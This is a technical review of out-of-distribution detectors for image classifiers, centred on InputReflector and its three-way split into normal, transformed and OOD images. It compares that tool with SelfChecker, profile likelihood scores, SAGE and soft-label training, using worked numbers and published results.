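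Suppose a classifier labels a brightened "7" as "1", but four of the five selected layers match it best with "7". SelfChecker raises an alarm and correctly suggests "7". If the classifier labels a shirt "0" and the five layers give 3, 8, 0, 8 and 1, SelfChecker also raises an alarm, but any label it suggests is wrong because the layers can only match the shirt to digits. If the layers give 0, 0, 8, 0 and 0, SelfChecker raises no alarm and the shirt passes as a "0".

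The tool is meant to find wrong predictions, and it will usually pass a blurred "7" that the classifier gets right, which is useful. But an alarm doesn't show whether the image belongs to one of the classifier's classes, so a system that acts on it can't determine whether to try to repair the answer or reject the image.

### Activation profiles

Merlo and colleagues, whose rotated clothing images appeared in the previous section, estimate how likely a network's internal activity is. They call the list of activation levels in a layer a computational profile, and they use the second-to-last layer. The method has four steps:

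1. For each class and neuron, collect the neuron's activation levels for the training images of that class.
2. Sort these levels into a histogram whose bins are one standard deviation wide. The share of images in a bin is the probability of that bin, and empty bins get a very small probability.
3. For a new image, take the class that the network predicts and look up the probability $p_i$ of the bin that each neuron $i$ falls into for that class.
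4. Add up the negative logarithms:

$$D(x) = -\sum_i \log p_i$$

With three neurons and probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.2, $D$ is about 3.2. If the third neuron falls into an empty bin with probability 0.0001, $D$ rises to 10.8, so a few unusual neurons can dominate the score. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, which treats the neurons as independent. They usually aren't, so $D$ is better understood as a score than as a true probability.

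The idea comes from surprise adequacy, which Kim, Feldt and Yoo introduced in 2019 for testing neural networks. It uses activation levels to measure how different an input is from the training data. Merlo and colleagues replace its assumption of bell-shaped distributions with histograms, because they found that activation levels were highly skewed, with many at or near zero. They also mention evidence that surprise adequacy works best on the final layers for MNIST but on deeper layers for CIFAR-10, so a method that reads one layer may not carry over to another dataset.

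In their test on Fashion-MNIST, misclassified rotated images had average scores between those of training images and those of random pixels for every class that received images of all three kinds. The distance between the groups varied greatly, as four of the ten classes show. The table gives averages, with standard deviations in brackets:

| Predicted class | Training images | Misclassified rotated images | Random pixels |
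|---|---|---|---|
| Trousers | 534 (142) | 1,673 (399) | 2,658 (294) |
| Pullover | 437 (173) | 642 (386) | 1,604 (239) |
| Sandal | 595 (132) | 675 (180) | no images |
| Shirt | 493 (179) | 925 (413) | 1,334 (199) |

A threshold three standard deviations above the training average would be about 960 for trousers and 990 for sandals. Most rotated images that the network classified as trousers would score above their threshold and raise an alarm, while most that it classified as sandals would not.

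### Rotated and shifted clothing under a sigma threshold

Marhaba (2022), in *Analysis of CNN Computational Profile Likelihood on Adversarial Attacks and Affine Transformations*, computed the average and standard deviation of $D$ over the correctly classified training images of each class, and flagged a new image as OOD if its score was more than 1.5, 2 or 3 standard deviations above the average. The printed formula doesn't match this description, because it divides the score by the standard deviation without first subtracting the average. The description must be right, because the formula would give a sandal image with the average score in Merlo and colleagues' table a value of about 4.5, which is above all three thresholds.

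Marhaba trained ten networks of different designs on Fashion-MNIST. At 3 standard deviations, the detector accepted on average 98.6% of the training images and 95.7% of the test images. At 1.5, it accepted 91.8% and 87.9%. Marhaba then rotated the training images about their centres and applied the same thresholds. These are the averages over the ten networks at 3 standard deviations:

| Rotation | Classified correctly | Flagged as OOD | Correct and accepted | Wrong and accepted |
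|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6° | 92.8% | 4.6% | 89.2% | 6.2% |
| 12° | 80.0% | 12.0% | 71.4% | 16.7% |
| 18° | 59.7% | 24.7% | 45.6% | 29.7% |
| 24° | 44.0% | 36.0% | 28.6% | 35.4% |
| 30° | 32.3% | 42.1% | 19.1% | 38.8% |

A person can easily recognise a shirt turned by 30°, so nearly all of these images count as transformed here. The detector flagged about two in five of them at that angle and accepted the rest. The networks classified 32.3% of the images correctly, but the detector discarded 13.2 percentage points of these. It also accepted 38.8 points of the 67.7% that the networks misclassified. The stricter threshold of 1.5 cut the accepted wrong answers to 23.6% of the images, but only 13.3% were then both correctly classified and accepted.

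Marhaba's main summary measure, No-Harm, is the share of images that the detector either flags or accepts and that are correctly classified when accepted. This makes sense for safety, but a detector that flags everything scores 100%. When five networks with the same design received images shifted by 15 pixels horizontally and vertically, the average No-Harm at 3 standard deviations was 98.3%, but only 0.1% of the images were both correctly classified and accepted.

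The shifted images also show how much the score depends on the network. A shift of 3 pixels in both directions leaves most clothes recognisable, and the ten designs flagged between 41.7% and 71.3% of these images at 3 standard deviations. A shift of 15 pixels leaves only a 13-by-13 corner of the original picture in view, 22% of its area, and the flagged share ranged from 17.1% to 99.7%. At least one network must therefore have flagged fewer images at 15 pixels than at 3, although the images were more damaged. One possible reason is that a mostly black picture leaves many neurons inactive, as training images commonly do. Because the score did not rise steadily with the strength of the transformation, no threshold on it could mark the point where an image stops being recognisable.

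### Three groups on one scale

Marhaba's results show a score splitting the transformed images. The problem is easier to see with a few numbers that also include images of new classes. Suppose a detector gives twelve images an unfamiliarity score from 1 to 12, where a higher score means less familiar:

| Group | Scores |
|---|---|
| Clean digits | 1, 2, 3, 5 |
| Transformed digits | 4 (brightened), 6 (lightly blurred), 8 (zoomed), 11 (strongly blurred) |
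| Clothing | 7 (trousers), 9 (shirt), 10 (shoe), 12 (bag) |

A paper that tested only clean digits and clothing would report a perfect detector, because every item of clothing scores higher than every clean digit. The AUROC is 100%, and a threshold between 5 and 7 separates the two groups without error.

With the transformed digits included, a threshold of 5.5 accepts the brightened digit but flags the other three and all the clothing. A threshold of 8.5 accepts all the transformed digits except the strongly blurred one, but it also accepts the trousers. At any threshold, the detector can only accept or flag an image.

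Adding a second threshold still can't sort these images correctly, because the groups' scores overlap. Images would count as normal below the first threshold, transformed between the two, and OOD above the second. The best pairs of thresholds, such as 5.5 and 8.5, get nine of the twelve images right. That pair labels the brightened digit normal, the trousers transformed and the strongly blurred digit OOD. Other pairs that avoid one of these errors cause another. The AUROC for telling clothing from transformed digits is only 75%, since the clothing has the higher score in 12 of the 16 pairs of images.

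Two thresholds can therefore work only if the groups lie in order along the scale with little overlap. Ordinary classifier training doesn't ensure this. *A Shared Encoder Is Not a Shared Task* reports a real case of the same failure, in which performance on altered CIFAR-10 images drops to nearly the level of guessing.

### A combined score from 2025

Combining several measures might be expected to help, since each has different weaknesses. Schreyer, Anderson and Thompson (2025), in *Generalization is not a universal guarantee*, built such a score, called SAGE. They train a separate network called a supervised autoencoder, which compresses an image into an embedding, reconstructs the image from it, and also predicts the class. From this network they take three measures of unfamiliarity:

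- the average distance from the image's embedding to its 100 nearest training embeddings
- the error of the reconstruction
- the classifier's lack of confidence, after an adjustment that brings its confidence closer to its true accuracy

For each of three measures, SAGE calculates the share of training images with a more extreme value. Its score is the geometric mean of these shares, so a low score means the image is unfamiliar.

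The test used 8,000 MNIST test images and eight altered versions of each: horizontal and vertical flips, inverted pixel values, Gaussian blur with $\sigma = 2$, weak and strong noise, and weak and strong elastic stretching. The average score was 0.444 for training images, 0.441 for unaltered test images and 0.075 for altered ones. A threshold of 0.1 kept 93.7% of the training images.

They then used the SAGE score to filter images for an independent digit classifier. The classifier's F1 score, which combines the rate of wrong labels with the rate of missed ones, was 0.99 on unaltered test images and 0.76 on altered ones. Discarding images with a SAGE score below 0.05 raised the F1 score on altered images to 0.90. On CIFAR-10, with two further colour alterations, a threshold of 0.2 raised a classifier's average precision on altered images from 0.44 to 0.86. These gains come from discarding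 images, not from classifying them better, so they are less useful to a system that still has to deal with the discarded images.

The tests also show why Schreyer and colleagues combined measures. Blurred CIFAR-10 images had a lower reconstruction error than the original training images, probably because a blurred image has less fine detail to reconstruct. By that measure alone they would look more familiar than normal images, but their greater distance from training embeddings and lower confidence still distinguished them. By contrast, images with strong colour noise had perfect classifier confidence but a high reconstruction error and distance.

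These patterns could help distinguish kinds of unfamiliarity, but the geometric mean discards them. Suppose a blurred "7" gets shares of 0.01 for distance, 0.9 for reconstruction and 0.02 for confidence, and a shirt gets 0.02, 0.01 and 0.9. Both products are 0.00018, so both images have a SAGE score of about 0.056. A detector that kept the three shares separate could tell the two images apart.

Schreyer and colleagues did not test images of new classes, so we don't know how SAGE would score a shirt. A shirt could hardly score lower than most of the altered MNIST images, which already scored at or near zero, the lowest possible value. Only mild changes such as weak stretching scored noticeably higher. SAGE is a good filter for a system that should accept only images like its training data, but it would probably reject altered but readable digits along with shirts.

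Flips caused a different error. A "5" flipped vertically can look like a "2", and SAGE could not detect such images. Schreyer and colleagues call them imposters. They removed the imposters from the later MNIST analysis and saw none in CIFAR-10. An imposter looks like a normal image of another class, so a score that measures only familiarity should not be expected to catch it.

### One statistic for brightened images and new datasets

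A test of whole collections of images has the same ambiguity. Yeh and Yang (2025), in *Uncertainty of Network Topology with Applications to Out-of-Distribution Detection*, use a Bayesian neural network, whose weights follow probability distributions instead of having fixed values. For each image, they draw several sets of weights, record which connections carry the strongest signals with each set, and measure how much this pattern varies between sets. They compare the distribution of this measure for a new collection with its distribution for the training images, and treat a p-value below 0.05 as evidence of a shift.

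The experiments used small networks trained on SVHN, MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, with every image converted to 28 by 28 greyscale. For the MNIST network, the p-value was 0.946 for MNIST itself and 0.001 for each of the other three datasets, including CIFAR-10. The Fashion-MNIST network also gave 0.001 for the other datasets, but 0.053 for Fashion-MNIST itself, close to a false alarm. The result for the SVHN network on CIFAR-10 is unclear, because the table gives a p-value of 0.026 while the text describes the pair as a miss. That network was only 70.36% accurate on SVHN.

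In a second experiment, Yeh and Yang added random noise to Fashion-MNIST images and raised the noise's average from 0 towards 0.5, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. The comparison images had the same amount of noise with an average of 0, so the experiment mostly tested brightening. The test reported a shift more often as the images grew brighter. A significant result can therefore mean brighter images of clothes or a different dataset. Yeh and Yang count both as OOD, which fits their aim of detecting any change in the input distribution. An operator deciding whether to adjust the camera or stop the classifier would need another test, and it would have to work on single images to decide about any particular input.

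When Yeh and Yang added mild noise to the training images, the test became less sensitive to the shift, which they interpret as greater robustness. Strong noise could have the opposite effect. The same set of bright images may therefore raise an alarm for one network but not for another trained on the same clothing images with a different amount of noise.

### How training changes the ranking of scores

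Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, tested 22 scores and found none that was consistently better than the others, so developers can't simply choose the best one and study its errors. They tested the scores on VGG-13, a convolutional network trained from scratch, and on a vision transformer pretrained on other images and then fine-tuned. They trained each network on four datasets, including CIFAR-10, using three training methods with five random starts each. The OOD images came from six other datasets, which they sorted into near, middle and far by their distance in CLIP's embedding. For each setting, they identified the scores that were statistically indistinguishable from the best.

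| Task | VGG-13: scores often among the best | Vision transformer: scores often among the best |
|---|---|---|
| Finding misclassified ID images | scores based on class probabilities | scores based on class probabilities |
| Near OOD datasets | scores based on the size of the logits | no consistent family |
| Middle | class-typical embeddings, distance to class boundaries, logit size | error in reconstructing the embedding |
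| Far | class-typical embeddings, distance to class boundaries, nearest neighbours | parts of the embedding that the main training directions don't explain, and related scores |

The first row matters for transformed images. Probability scores were good at finding known-class images that the network misclassified, but other scores were better at finding foreign datasets. A misclassified blurred "7" is a mistake on a known class, and a shirt is a foreign image, so the best score for one may not be the best for the other. This is an inference, because Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier did not test blurred or brightened images. They also compared OOD images only with ID images that the network classified correctly. This separates the two tasks in the results, but a deployed system has to handle them together.

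The Mahalanobis score shows how much detection performance can depend on training. On VGG-13 it was mostly outside the leading group, but it joined that group for far datasets when the network was trained with Deep Gamblers, a method that lets the network abstain but penalises it for doing so. A later version that normalises the embeddings beat the original in 93% of the comparisons on VGG-13 and 61% on the transformer, yet rarely reached the leading group on these datasets. On ImageNet, it was the best score more often than any other. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier also cite a benchmark by Krumpl and colleagues, who tested 21 detectors on 56 networks with the same architecture but different training recipes and found none that was best on all of them.

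Some of this variation is predictable. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier measured how tightly each class's training embeddings cluster and how regularly the clusters are arranged. Networks with similar measurements tended to work best with similar scores, with correlations between 0.37 and 0.70. They then used the VGG-13 results to train a model that recommends a shortlist of scores from these measurements alone, and tested it on ResNet-18, another convolutional network. The best score on the shortlist came 55% to 80% closer to the best available score than the strongest single score did. This comparison favours the shortlist, because a user wouldn't know which of its roughly eight scores was best. Random shortlists of the same size did worse on ResNet-18, but about as well on fine-tuned transformers and on 47 ImageNet networks.

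## Detectors trained on images between normal and out-of-distribution

InputReflector uses blurred copies of the training images to train an extra network that places normal, transformed and OOD images in that order along one scale, so that two thresholds can separate them. The tool sends normal images to the classifier, raises an alarm for OOD images, and passes transformed images to a repair step.

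### Siamese networks and triplet loss

InputReflector's detector is a Siamese network, which consists of copies of one network that share weights. Each copy turns one image into an embedding. Training adjusts the weights so that the embeddings of similar images end up close together and those of dissimilar images far apart. In the usual version, two images count as similar if they have the same label. *Image similarity estimation using a Siamese Network with a contrastive loss* (Mehdi, 2021) shows how to program this version. Bromley and colleagues introduced the design in 1993 to compare handwritten signatures.

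Triplet loss, which comes from the face-recognition system FaceNet, trains such a network on three images at a time: an anchor, a positive image with the same label, and a negative image with a different label. With $D$ for the distance between two embeddings and $\alpha$ for a margin, the loss is

$$L_{\text{triplet}} = \max\big(D(\text{anchor},\text{positive}) - D(\text{anchor},\text{negative}) + \alpha,\ 0\big)$$

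Suppose the anchor is a "7", another "7" lies 0.4 away, a "1" lies 0.7 away, and the margin is 0.5. The loss is 0.4 − 0.7 + 0.5 = 0.2. Training changes the weights until the "1" is at least 0.5 farther away than the other "7". The loss is then zero, and the three images no longer affect the weights.

### The three-part loss

Xiao and colleagues keep the margins but replace differences in label with differences in blur. Their loss compares images that all have the same label: two clean ones, one blurred to its crash degree, and one blurred so strongly that they count it as OOD. Let $d$ be the distance between the two clean images, $d'$ the distance from a clean image to the blurred one, and $d''$ the distance from a clean image to the very blurred one. The loss is

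$$L = \max(d - d' + m_1,\ 0) + \max(d' - d - m_2,\ 0) + \max(d - d'' + m_2,\ 0)$$

where the margins $m_1$ and $m_2$ are 0.5 and 1.0 by default. The first term penalises a blurred image that is not at least 0.5 farther away than the other clean image. The second penalises a blurred image that is more than 1.0 farther away, and the third penalises a very blurred image that is less than 1.0 farther away.

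With distances of 0.2, 0.6 and 1.1, the terms are:

- 0.2 − 0.6 + 0.5 = 0.1
- 0.6 − 0.2 − 1.0 = −0.6, which counts as 0
- 0.2 − 1.1 + 1.0 = 0.1

The loss is 0.2, and training will mostly push the two blurred images outwards. If the clean images stay 0.2 apart, the loss reaches zero once the blurred image is at a distance between 0.7 and 1.2 and the very blurred one is at 1.2 or more.

This forces a gap of 0.5 between clean and blurred images but no gap between blurred and very blurred ones. For example, a blurred "7" at 1.19 and a very blurred one at 1.21 give a loss of zero. In the second term, Xiao and colleagues compare $d''$ with $d + 1.0$ rather than with $d'$ because $d + 1.0$ is a smaller upper bound for $d'$, but this also allows the two groups to have no gap between them.

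The network starts with the classifier's own feature layers. According to the 2021 preprint, these are followed by as many new layers as the classifier has classification layers. The preprint gives the distance as squared Euclidean in one place and Euclidean in another. Squaring doesn't change which image is nearest, but it changes how far apart two distances must be to meet a given margin. For example, distances of 0.6 and 1.1 differ by 0.5, while their squares differ by 0.85.

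The loss uses no images from outside the classifier's classes, so very blurred digits are its only examples of out-of-distribution inputs. A shirt, unlike a blurred digit, has sharp edges, and nothing in the training determines how far it will be from the digits. The loss also compares distances within one class, while the runtime check uses the distance to the nearest training image of any class. A blurred "7" may be far enough from the clean sevens and still be close to a clean "1".

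### The two thresholds

After training, InputReflector stores the embeddings of all the training images. For a new image $x$, it finds the distance $\delta(x)$ to the nearest of them and applies two thresholds:

| Distance to the nearest training image | Decision |
|---|---|
| $\delta(x) < K_{in}$ | normal |
| $K_{in} \le \delta(x) \le K_{out}$ | transformed |
| $\delta(x) > K_{out}$ | OOD |

If $K_{in}$ were 0.6 and $K_{out}$ 1.1, a clean "7" at a distance of 0.3 would count as normal, a brightened one at 0.8 as transformed, and a shirt at 1.5 as OOD.

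Xiao and colleagues explain their choice of thresholds only briefly. They define $K_{in}$ as the distance from a normal image to its most different transformed version, and $K_{out}$ as the distance to the most similar OOD image. The first definition contradicts their rule, because every transformed version would lie within $K_{in}$ and count as normal. For the rule to work, $K_{in}$ should be the distance to the least different transformed version.

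They measure how far each validation image is from its nearest training image and select both thresholds from these distances. They don't report the threshold values, the selection criterion, or whether the validation images included blurred copies. Clean images would be enough to set $K_{in}$. For example, a developer could set it to the distance that 95% of clean validation images stay below, which would send 5% of normal images to the repair step. Setting $K_{out}$ also requires transformed or OOD images, because clean images can't show where the boundary between those two groups lies.

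### Results on six transformations

Xiao and colleagues tested the detector on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, using the small ConvNet and the larger VGG-16 and ResNet-20 as classifiers for each dataset. With six transformations, this gives 54 combinations, and each reported figure is an average of five runs. They trained the detector only on blur, so the other five transformations were new to it.

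They tested whether the detector could tell transformed images from normal ones, and whether it could tell OOD images from normal and transformed images together. They compared it with Generalized ODIN, which they had to program themselves because its developers had not released their code. The table shows AUROCs in percent. The rows for single transformations are averages over the nine pairs of dataset and classifier.

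| Transformation | Transformed against normal: InputReflector | Transformed against normal: Generalized ODIN | OOD against the rest: InputReflector | OOD against the rest: Generalized ODIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blur | 95.0 | 76.4 | 75.3 | 69.4 |
| Brightness | 90.8 | 74.9 | 82.6 | 70.4 |
| Contrast | 93.6 | 78.1 | 80.0 | 70.0 |
| Zoom | 88.0 | 70.6 | 84.2 | 74.2 |
| Rotation | 75.1 | 61.4 | 70.6 | 58.4 |
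| Shear | 81.5 | 62.0 | 78.2 | 56.8 |
| All six | 87.33 | 70.58 | 78.49 | 66.54 |

SelfChecker, which Xiao and colleagues included only in the first test, averaged about 58%. In that test, InputReflector had a higher AUROC than Generalized ODIN in 45 of the 54 combinations. Xiao and colleagues name only CIFAR-10 with ConvNet as an exception, but that accounts for only five of the other nine. The remaining four all involve rotation or shear, with differences of 2 to 6 points.

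The comparison is slightly uneven, because InputReflector learned from altered images and Generalized ODIN did not. But InputReflector's advantage extends beyond blur. On the five transformations new to InputReflector, it averaged 85.8%, against 69.4% for Generalized ODIN. Some of Generalized ODIN's results were worse than guessing. On sheared Fashion-MNIST images with ConvNet, its AUROC was 26%, so it usually rated the sheared clothes as more familiar than the originals.

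The 2021 preprint covered only the first four transformations and reported higher averages, 91.84% for transformed images and 80.52% for OOD images. The 2022 paper reports the same results for those four, so its averages are lower only because it adds rotation and shear.

With the thresholds that Xiao and colleagues chose, the detector recognised 75.53% of transformed images on average. They don't report how many normal images it labelled as transformed with those thresholds, or whether it labelled the remaining transformed images as normal or OOD. The latter matters because a transformed image labelled as normal goes to a classifier that is certain to get it wrong, while one labelled as OOD only causes a needless alarm.

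They also plot the learned embeddings, where normal, transformed and OOD images form separate clusters, with the OOD images farthest from the normal ones. The plot covers only the digits "2" and "7" from the easiest dataset. It uses t-SNE, which draws high-dimensional data in two dimensions and keeps neighbours together but does not reliably preserve the distances between clusters.

### False alarms at 95% detection

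For OOD images, InputReflector's TNR at 95% TPR averages 44.4% over the nine pairs, compared with 25.0% for Generalized ODIN. At a threshold that catches 95% of the OOD images, InputReflector therefore also flags an average of 55.6% of the images of known classes. Given 1,000 images of known classes and 20 OOD images, it would correctly flag 19 and wrongly flag about 556, so only about one alarm in 30 would be justified. If each alarm goes to a person, as Xiao and colleagues intend, that person would have to check more than half of all images.

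The average doesn't show which images cause the false alarms, but four of the individual results do. All four come from ConvNet:

| Test | TNR, transformed against normal | TNR, OOD against the rest |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, blur | 99.99% | 50.11% |
| MNIST, brightness | 99.96% | 49.96% |
| MNIST, contrast | 100.0% | 49.90% |
| Fashion-MNIST, blur | 99.97% | 50.05% |

The first column means that almost every normal image lay closer to the training images than almost every transformed one. The second column is very close to 50% in all four tests. The images that should pass in the OOD test are probably half normal and half transformed, since each test image has one transformed copy for each transformation. A threshold that passes only the closer half passes the normal images and flags the transformed ones. So to catch 95% of the OOD images in these tests, the detector had to flag about 95%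 or more of the transformed images, although people can recognise them.

The AUROCs support the same conclusion. For blurred MNIST images, the AUROC for OOD against the rest was 69.29%. With equal numbers of normal and blurred images, this is the average of the AUROC against normal images and the AUROC against blurred ones. If the OOD images scored higher than the normal images in every pair, they scored higher than the blurred digits in only 39% of pairs. If they scored higher than the normal images in 90% of pairs, the figure for blurred digits is 49%. In both cases, the detector is no better than guessing at telling a blurred digit from an OOD image. One reason may be that the loss includes no gap between blurred and very blurred images.

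On CIFAR-10, the other threshold is the weaker one. For brightened images with ConvNet, the AUROC was 95.39% for OOD against the rest, but only 75.23% for transformed against normal images, with a TNR of 18.08%. OOD images were easy to detect, while many brightened photographs were hard to tell from normal ones. The dataset averages show the same reversal. For transformed against normal images they are 95.4% on MNIST, 90.0% on Fashion-MNIST and 76.6% on CIFAR-10, and for OOD images they are 78.5%, 74.8% and 82.2%. A detector for three groups needs both thresholds to work on the same data, and few combinations come close. One that does is sheared MNIST digits with ConvNet, with AUROCs of 98.97% and 90.17%.

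### Two kinds of OOD image in one figure

Xiao and colleagues report only one OOD figure, an average AUROC of 78.49%, for foreign datasets and extremely transformed images together. The AUROC for such a mixture is the average of the AUROCs for its parts, weighted by their size. If the two kinds were equally common, 78.49% could come from 100% for the extreme images and 57% for the foreign datasets, or the reverse, or 78% for both. Some extreme images, such as those brightened to a white rectangle, must be very easy to detect, so the figure for foreign datasets alone may be lower than 78%. It can't be calculated from the published results.

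Many other methods exceed 90% on CIFAR-10 against SVHN, but they usually don't have to accept transformed images in the same test, which would be much harder.

### Where the detector fails

Fashion-MNIST with VGG-16 is the only pair on which Generalized ODIN detected OOD images slightly better on average than InputReflector, with 67.41% against 66.67%. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to the resemblance between trousers and the digit "1". That may contribute, but trousers are only one of ten classes, and InputReflector did worse on blur (57.58%) and rotation (58.36%) than on contrast (70.30%). With ConvNet and the same two datasets, it reached 81.98% on contrast. The resemblance can't explain such a large difference between the classifiers, so the features the detector takes from VGG-16 probably matter more.

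On CIFAR-10 with ConvNet, the detector separated transformed from normal images with an average AUROC of 71.83% and a TNR of 19.51%, compared with 78.38% and 50.48% for Generalized ODIN. Xiao and colleagues say ConvNet is too simple to provide informative embeddings for CIFAR-10, but their other results only partly support this. ResNet-20 was hardly more accurate than ConvNet on clean CIFAR-10 images (81.62% against 80.17%), yet its detector's average AUROC was 82.99%. VGG-16 was the most accurate, at 88.95%, but its detector averaged only 75.04%. ConvNet's detector also reached 90.61% on blurred images, the only alteration it had seen in training, but between 55% and 76% on the others. Poor transfer from blur to other alterations is therefore at least as good an explanation for its low average.

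Rotation was the hardest transformation in both tests. On CIFAR-10 with ConvNet, the AUROC for rotated against normal images was 55.10%, close to guessing. For OOD images against the rest, the average TNR over the nine pairs was about 22%, so a detector that catches 95% of OOD images would also flag about 78% of the normal and rotated ones. Blur removes edges and fine detail, whereas rotation keeps them and changes their direction, so training on blur gives a network little basis for placing rotated images at a suitable distance. The test images may also explain part of the poor result, because some of the rotated images labelled "OOD" are probably easy to recognise.

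In a side experiment, Xiao and colleagues applied the detector to images from four tools designed to cause classifier errors. The average AUROC for telling these images from normal ones ranged from 79.25% for RobOT to 52.30% for DLFuzz. They interpret a low figure as a sign that the tool's images are too similar to the training data to make good tests. But the classifiers got every DLFuzz image wrong, so the detector also failed to separate error-causing images from normal ones. An image can resemble the training data in the detector's embedding and still be misclassified.

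Training on a second transformation did not help InputReflector with unfamiliar ones, at least in the test by Xiao and colleagues. They trained it on blur and zoom together and report 2.48% higher accuracy than with blur alone. In their printed figures the gain is smaller, from 80.09% to 80.57% averaged over all 54 combinations. They measured the accuracy of the whole tool, after repair, on normal and transformed images together, and don't give detection results for this version. Almost all of the gain comes from zoom, which the new version had seen in training. On the four transformations that were still new to it, accuracy fell from 76.8% to 76.0%.

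### Soft labels for corrupted images

InputReflector forces altered images into two groups. Techapanurak, Dang and Okatani (2021), in *Bridging In- and Out-of-distribution Samples for Their Better Discriminability*, instead place altered images on a continuous scale between ID and OOD. They have no separate detector and retrain the classifier itself:

1. They train a classifier on clean images.
2. They apply 75 corruptions to the training images, made up of 15 types at five severity levels, and measure the classifier's accuracy on each corrupted set.
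3. They train a new classifier from scratch on clean images and corrupted ones, corrupting about one image in five. A corrupted image gets a soft label, meaning target probabilities for all the classes. The true class gets the accuracy from step 2, and the other classes share the rest equally.
4. At runtime, they compute the entropy of the softmax probabilities, a measure of how evenly these are spread over the classes, and flag an image if the entropy is above a threshold.

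Suppose the first classifier gets 55% of moderately blurred digits right. A "7" with this blur then has a target of 55% for "7" and 5% for each of the other nine digits. If accuracy at the strongest blur is 10%, the target is 10% for every digit, the same label that Outlier Exposure gives to outliers. A network that matched these targets exactly would produce an entropy of 0 for a clean "7", 1.68 for the moderately blurred one and 2.30 for the strongly blurred one. In step 3, they pick corruptions whose accuracies are spread as evenly as possible between that of random guessing and 100%.

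A preliminary experiment on CIFAR-100 shows why the researchers chose an intermediate label. They trained a Wide ResNet in several ways and tested each version on other datasets. The last row comes from their main experiment, in which the network trained only on clean images had a TNR of about 25%.

| Training | Accuracy on clean images | TNR at 95% TPR |
|---|---|---|
| Clean images only | 79.2% | 23.4% |
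| Corrupted images as known classes | 72.5% | 45.0% |
| Corrupted images as OOD | 76.6% | 85.1% |
| Adversarial images as OOD | 77.7% | 33.3% |
| Corrupted images with soft labels | 79.2% | 86.0% |

Soft labels hardly improved detection compared with treating all corrupted images as OOD. Their main benefit is that the classifier kept its accuracy on clean images. Most of the improvement in detection therefore comes from giving corrupted images uncertain labels of some kind, and how uncertain the labels are matters mainly for classification.

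Detection depended heavily on the choice of training corruptions. Training on a single type gave a TNR between 26% and 39% for 13 of the 15 types, but 78% for elastic distortion, which warps the image. Training on all 15 gave the 86% in the table. The task differed from InputReflector's, but the results make training on blur alone look risky. Detection also varied widely between foreign datasets, with a standard deviation of 27 points around the 86%.

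As in InputReflector, alteration is measured by the classifier's failures. If fog halves the first classifier's accuracy, foggy images get a label about halfway to OOD, even if people can still recognise them. Each label applies to a whole corruption level, so a clear truck and a bird that is no longer visible at the same level get the same probability for their true class.

Techapanurak and colleagues tested only whether their score separates clean images from images from other datasets, not how many readable blurred images it flags. They use one threshold, but two thresholds on the entropy would give a three-way rule like InputReflector's. The soft labels might suit this rule well because they place mild changes near clean images and severe ones near OOD, but that remains to be tested.

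### Training on recognisable transformations

Detectors that learn from outliers are usually trained only to separate known classes from new ones. Outlier Exposure does this by training the classifier to give outliers uniform probabilities. *The Best of Both Worlds* (2024) also describes a method that uses a margin, as in triplet loss, to separate the energies of known and new classes, where energy is a score calculated from the logits. In that paper's framework, corrupted images of known classes are a separate group that the classifier should still label correctly, and the detector only has to find new classes.

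*Shifting Transformation Learning for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Mohseni, Vahdat and Yadawa, 2021) also treats altered images as known, but trains the network to recognise how each image was altered. One set of feature layers feeds several small classifiers, called heads. The main head learns to classify the training images as usual. For each transformation, one extra head learns which version of it an image shows, for example a rotation by 0°, 90°, 180° or 270°, and another learns the original class from the transformed copy. The loss is the main head's error plus a weighted sum of the other heads' errors. The detector combines the class probabilities from the different heads and measures how far the result is from uniform, so an image that no head can classify confidently counts as OOD.

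The extra heads are necessary because the transformations are strong. When Mohseni and colleagues added the transformed images to the training set of an ordinary classifier, training didn't converge.

They found that the best transformations depend on the dataset. Rotation helped most on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-30, a 30-class subset of ImageNet, but was among the least useful on CIFAR-100. Sharpening and colour changes were among the best on CIFAR-100 but worked less well on CIFAR-10. But Xiao and colleagues chose blur for all three of their datasets because they considered it the most informative and representative transformation.

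Mohseni and colleagues automate the choice of transformations. They first search for the set that gives the lowest classification error on validation images, then adjust the weight of each transformation by the same criterion. Neither step needs OOD images. In a test on CIFAR-10 with CIFAR-100 as the OOD set, the AUROC was 90.36% with all seven transformations weighted equally and 93.12% after both steps. In a later version of the work, *Shifting Transformation Learning for Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Mohseni, Vahdat and Yadawa, 2022), they point out that contrastive learning instead divides transformations explicitly into those that should leave an image's embedding unchanged and those that should move it away. InputReflector makes a fixed choice of this kind, since its loss always pushes blurred images away.

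Average AUROC over six OOD datasets for each training set rose from an ordinary classifier's 88.98% to 95.67% on CIFAR-10, from 76.84% to 84.35% on CIFAR-100, and from 87.01% to 96.69% on ImageNet-30. RandAugment, a standard method of varying the training images, reached 92.72% on CIFAR-10 and 78.62% on CIFAR-100. These tests, like those of Techapanurak and colleagues, compare clean images with OOD ones, so they don't show whether the detector would accept a blurred photo of a dog.

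Mohseni and colleagues applied the same type and level of distortion to in-distribution and out-of-distribution images, testing 15 types at five levels. All the detectors got worse as the distortion increased. Mahalanobis and Gram Matrices, which use statistics of the network's inner layers, lost 5.24 and 4.23 points of AUROC, while Outlier Exposure and another detector based on class probabilities lost more than 14. This suggests that scores based on inner layers are less affected by poor image quality.

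But the test never mixes clean and distorted images. If fog raised every image's unfamiliarity score by the same amount, neither the ranking of foggy dogs and foggy shirts nor the AUROC would change, but a threshold chosen on clean images could flag every foggy image. The test therefore shows whether a detector works in constant fog with a threshold set for fog. InputReflector's test has faults, but it uses one threshold for clean and altered images together, which is closer to what happens when fog comes and goes.

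### Work since InputReflector

InputReflector doesn't seem to have a direct successor that trains a detector on the same three groups of images. *On the Fly Input Refinement for Code Language Models* (2025) proposes the same two-step design for program code. It detects code that a model is likely to get wrong and then transforms it, without retraining the model.

Other papers address parts of the problem. *AugOracle* (2025) deals with images that a classifier gets wrong although they belong to its training distribution. It checks them against robustness rules instead of training a detector, and its overhead stays constant as the model grows. *Enhancing Valid Test Input Generation with Distribution Awareness for Deep Neural Networks* (Zhang, Keung and colleagues, including Xiao, 2024) continues the side experiment with testing tools, using distribution checks to find generated test images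 that are invalid because they fall outside what the classifier learned.

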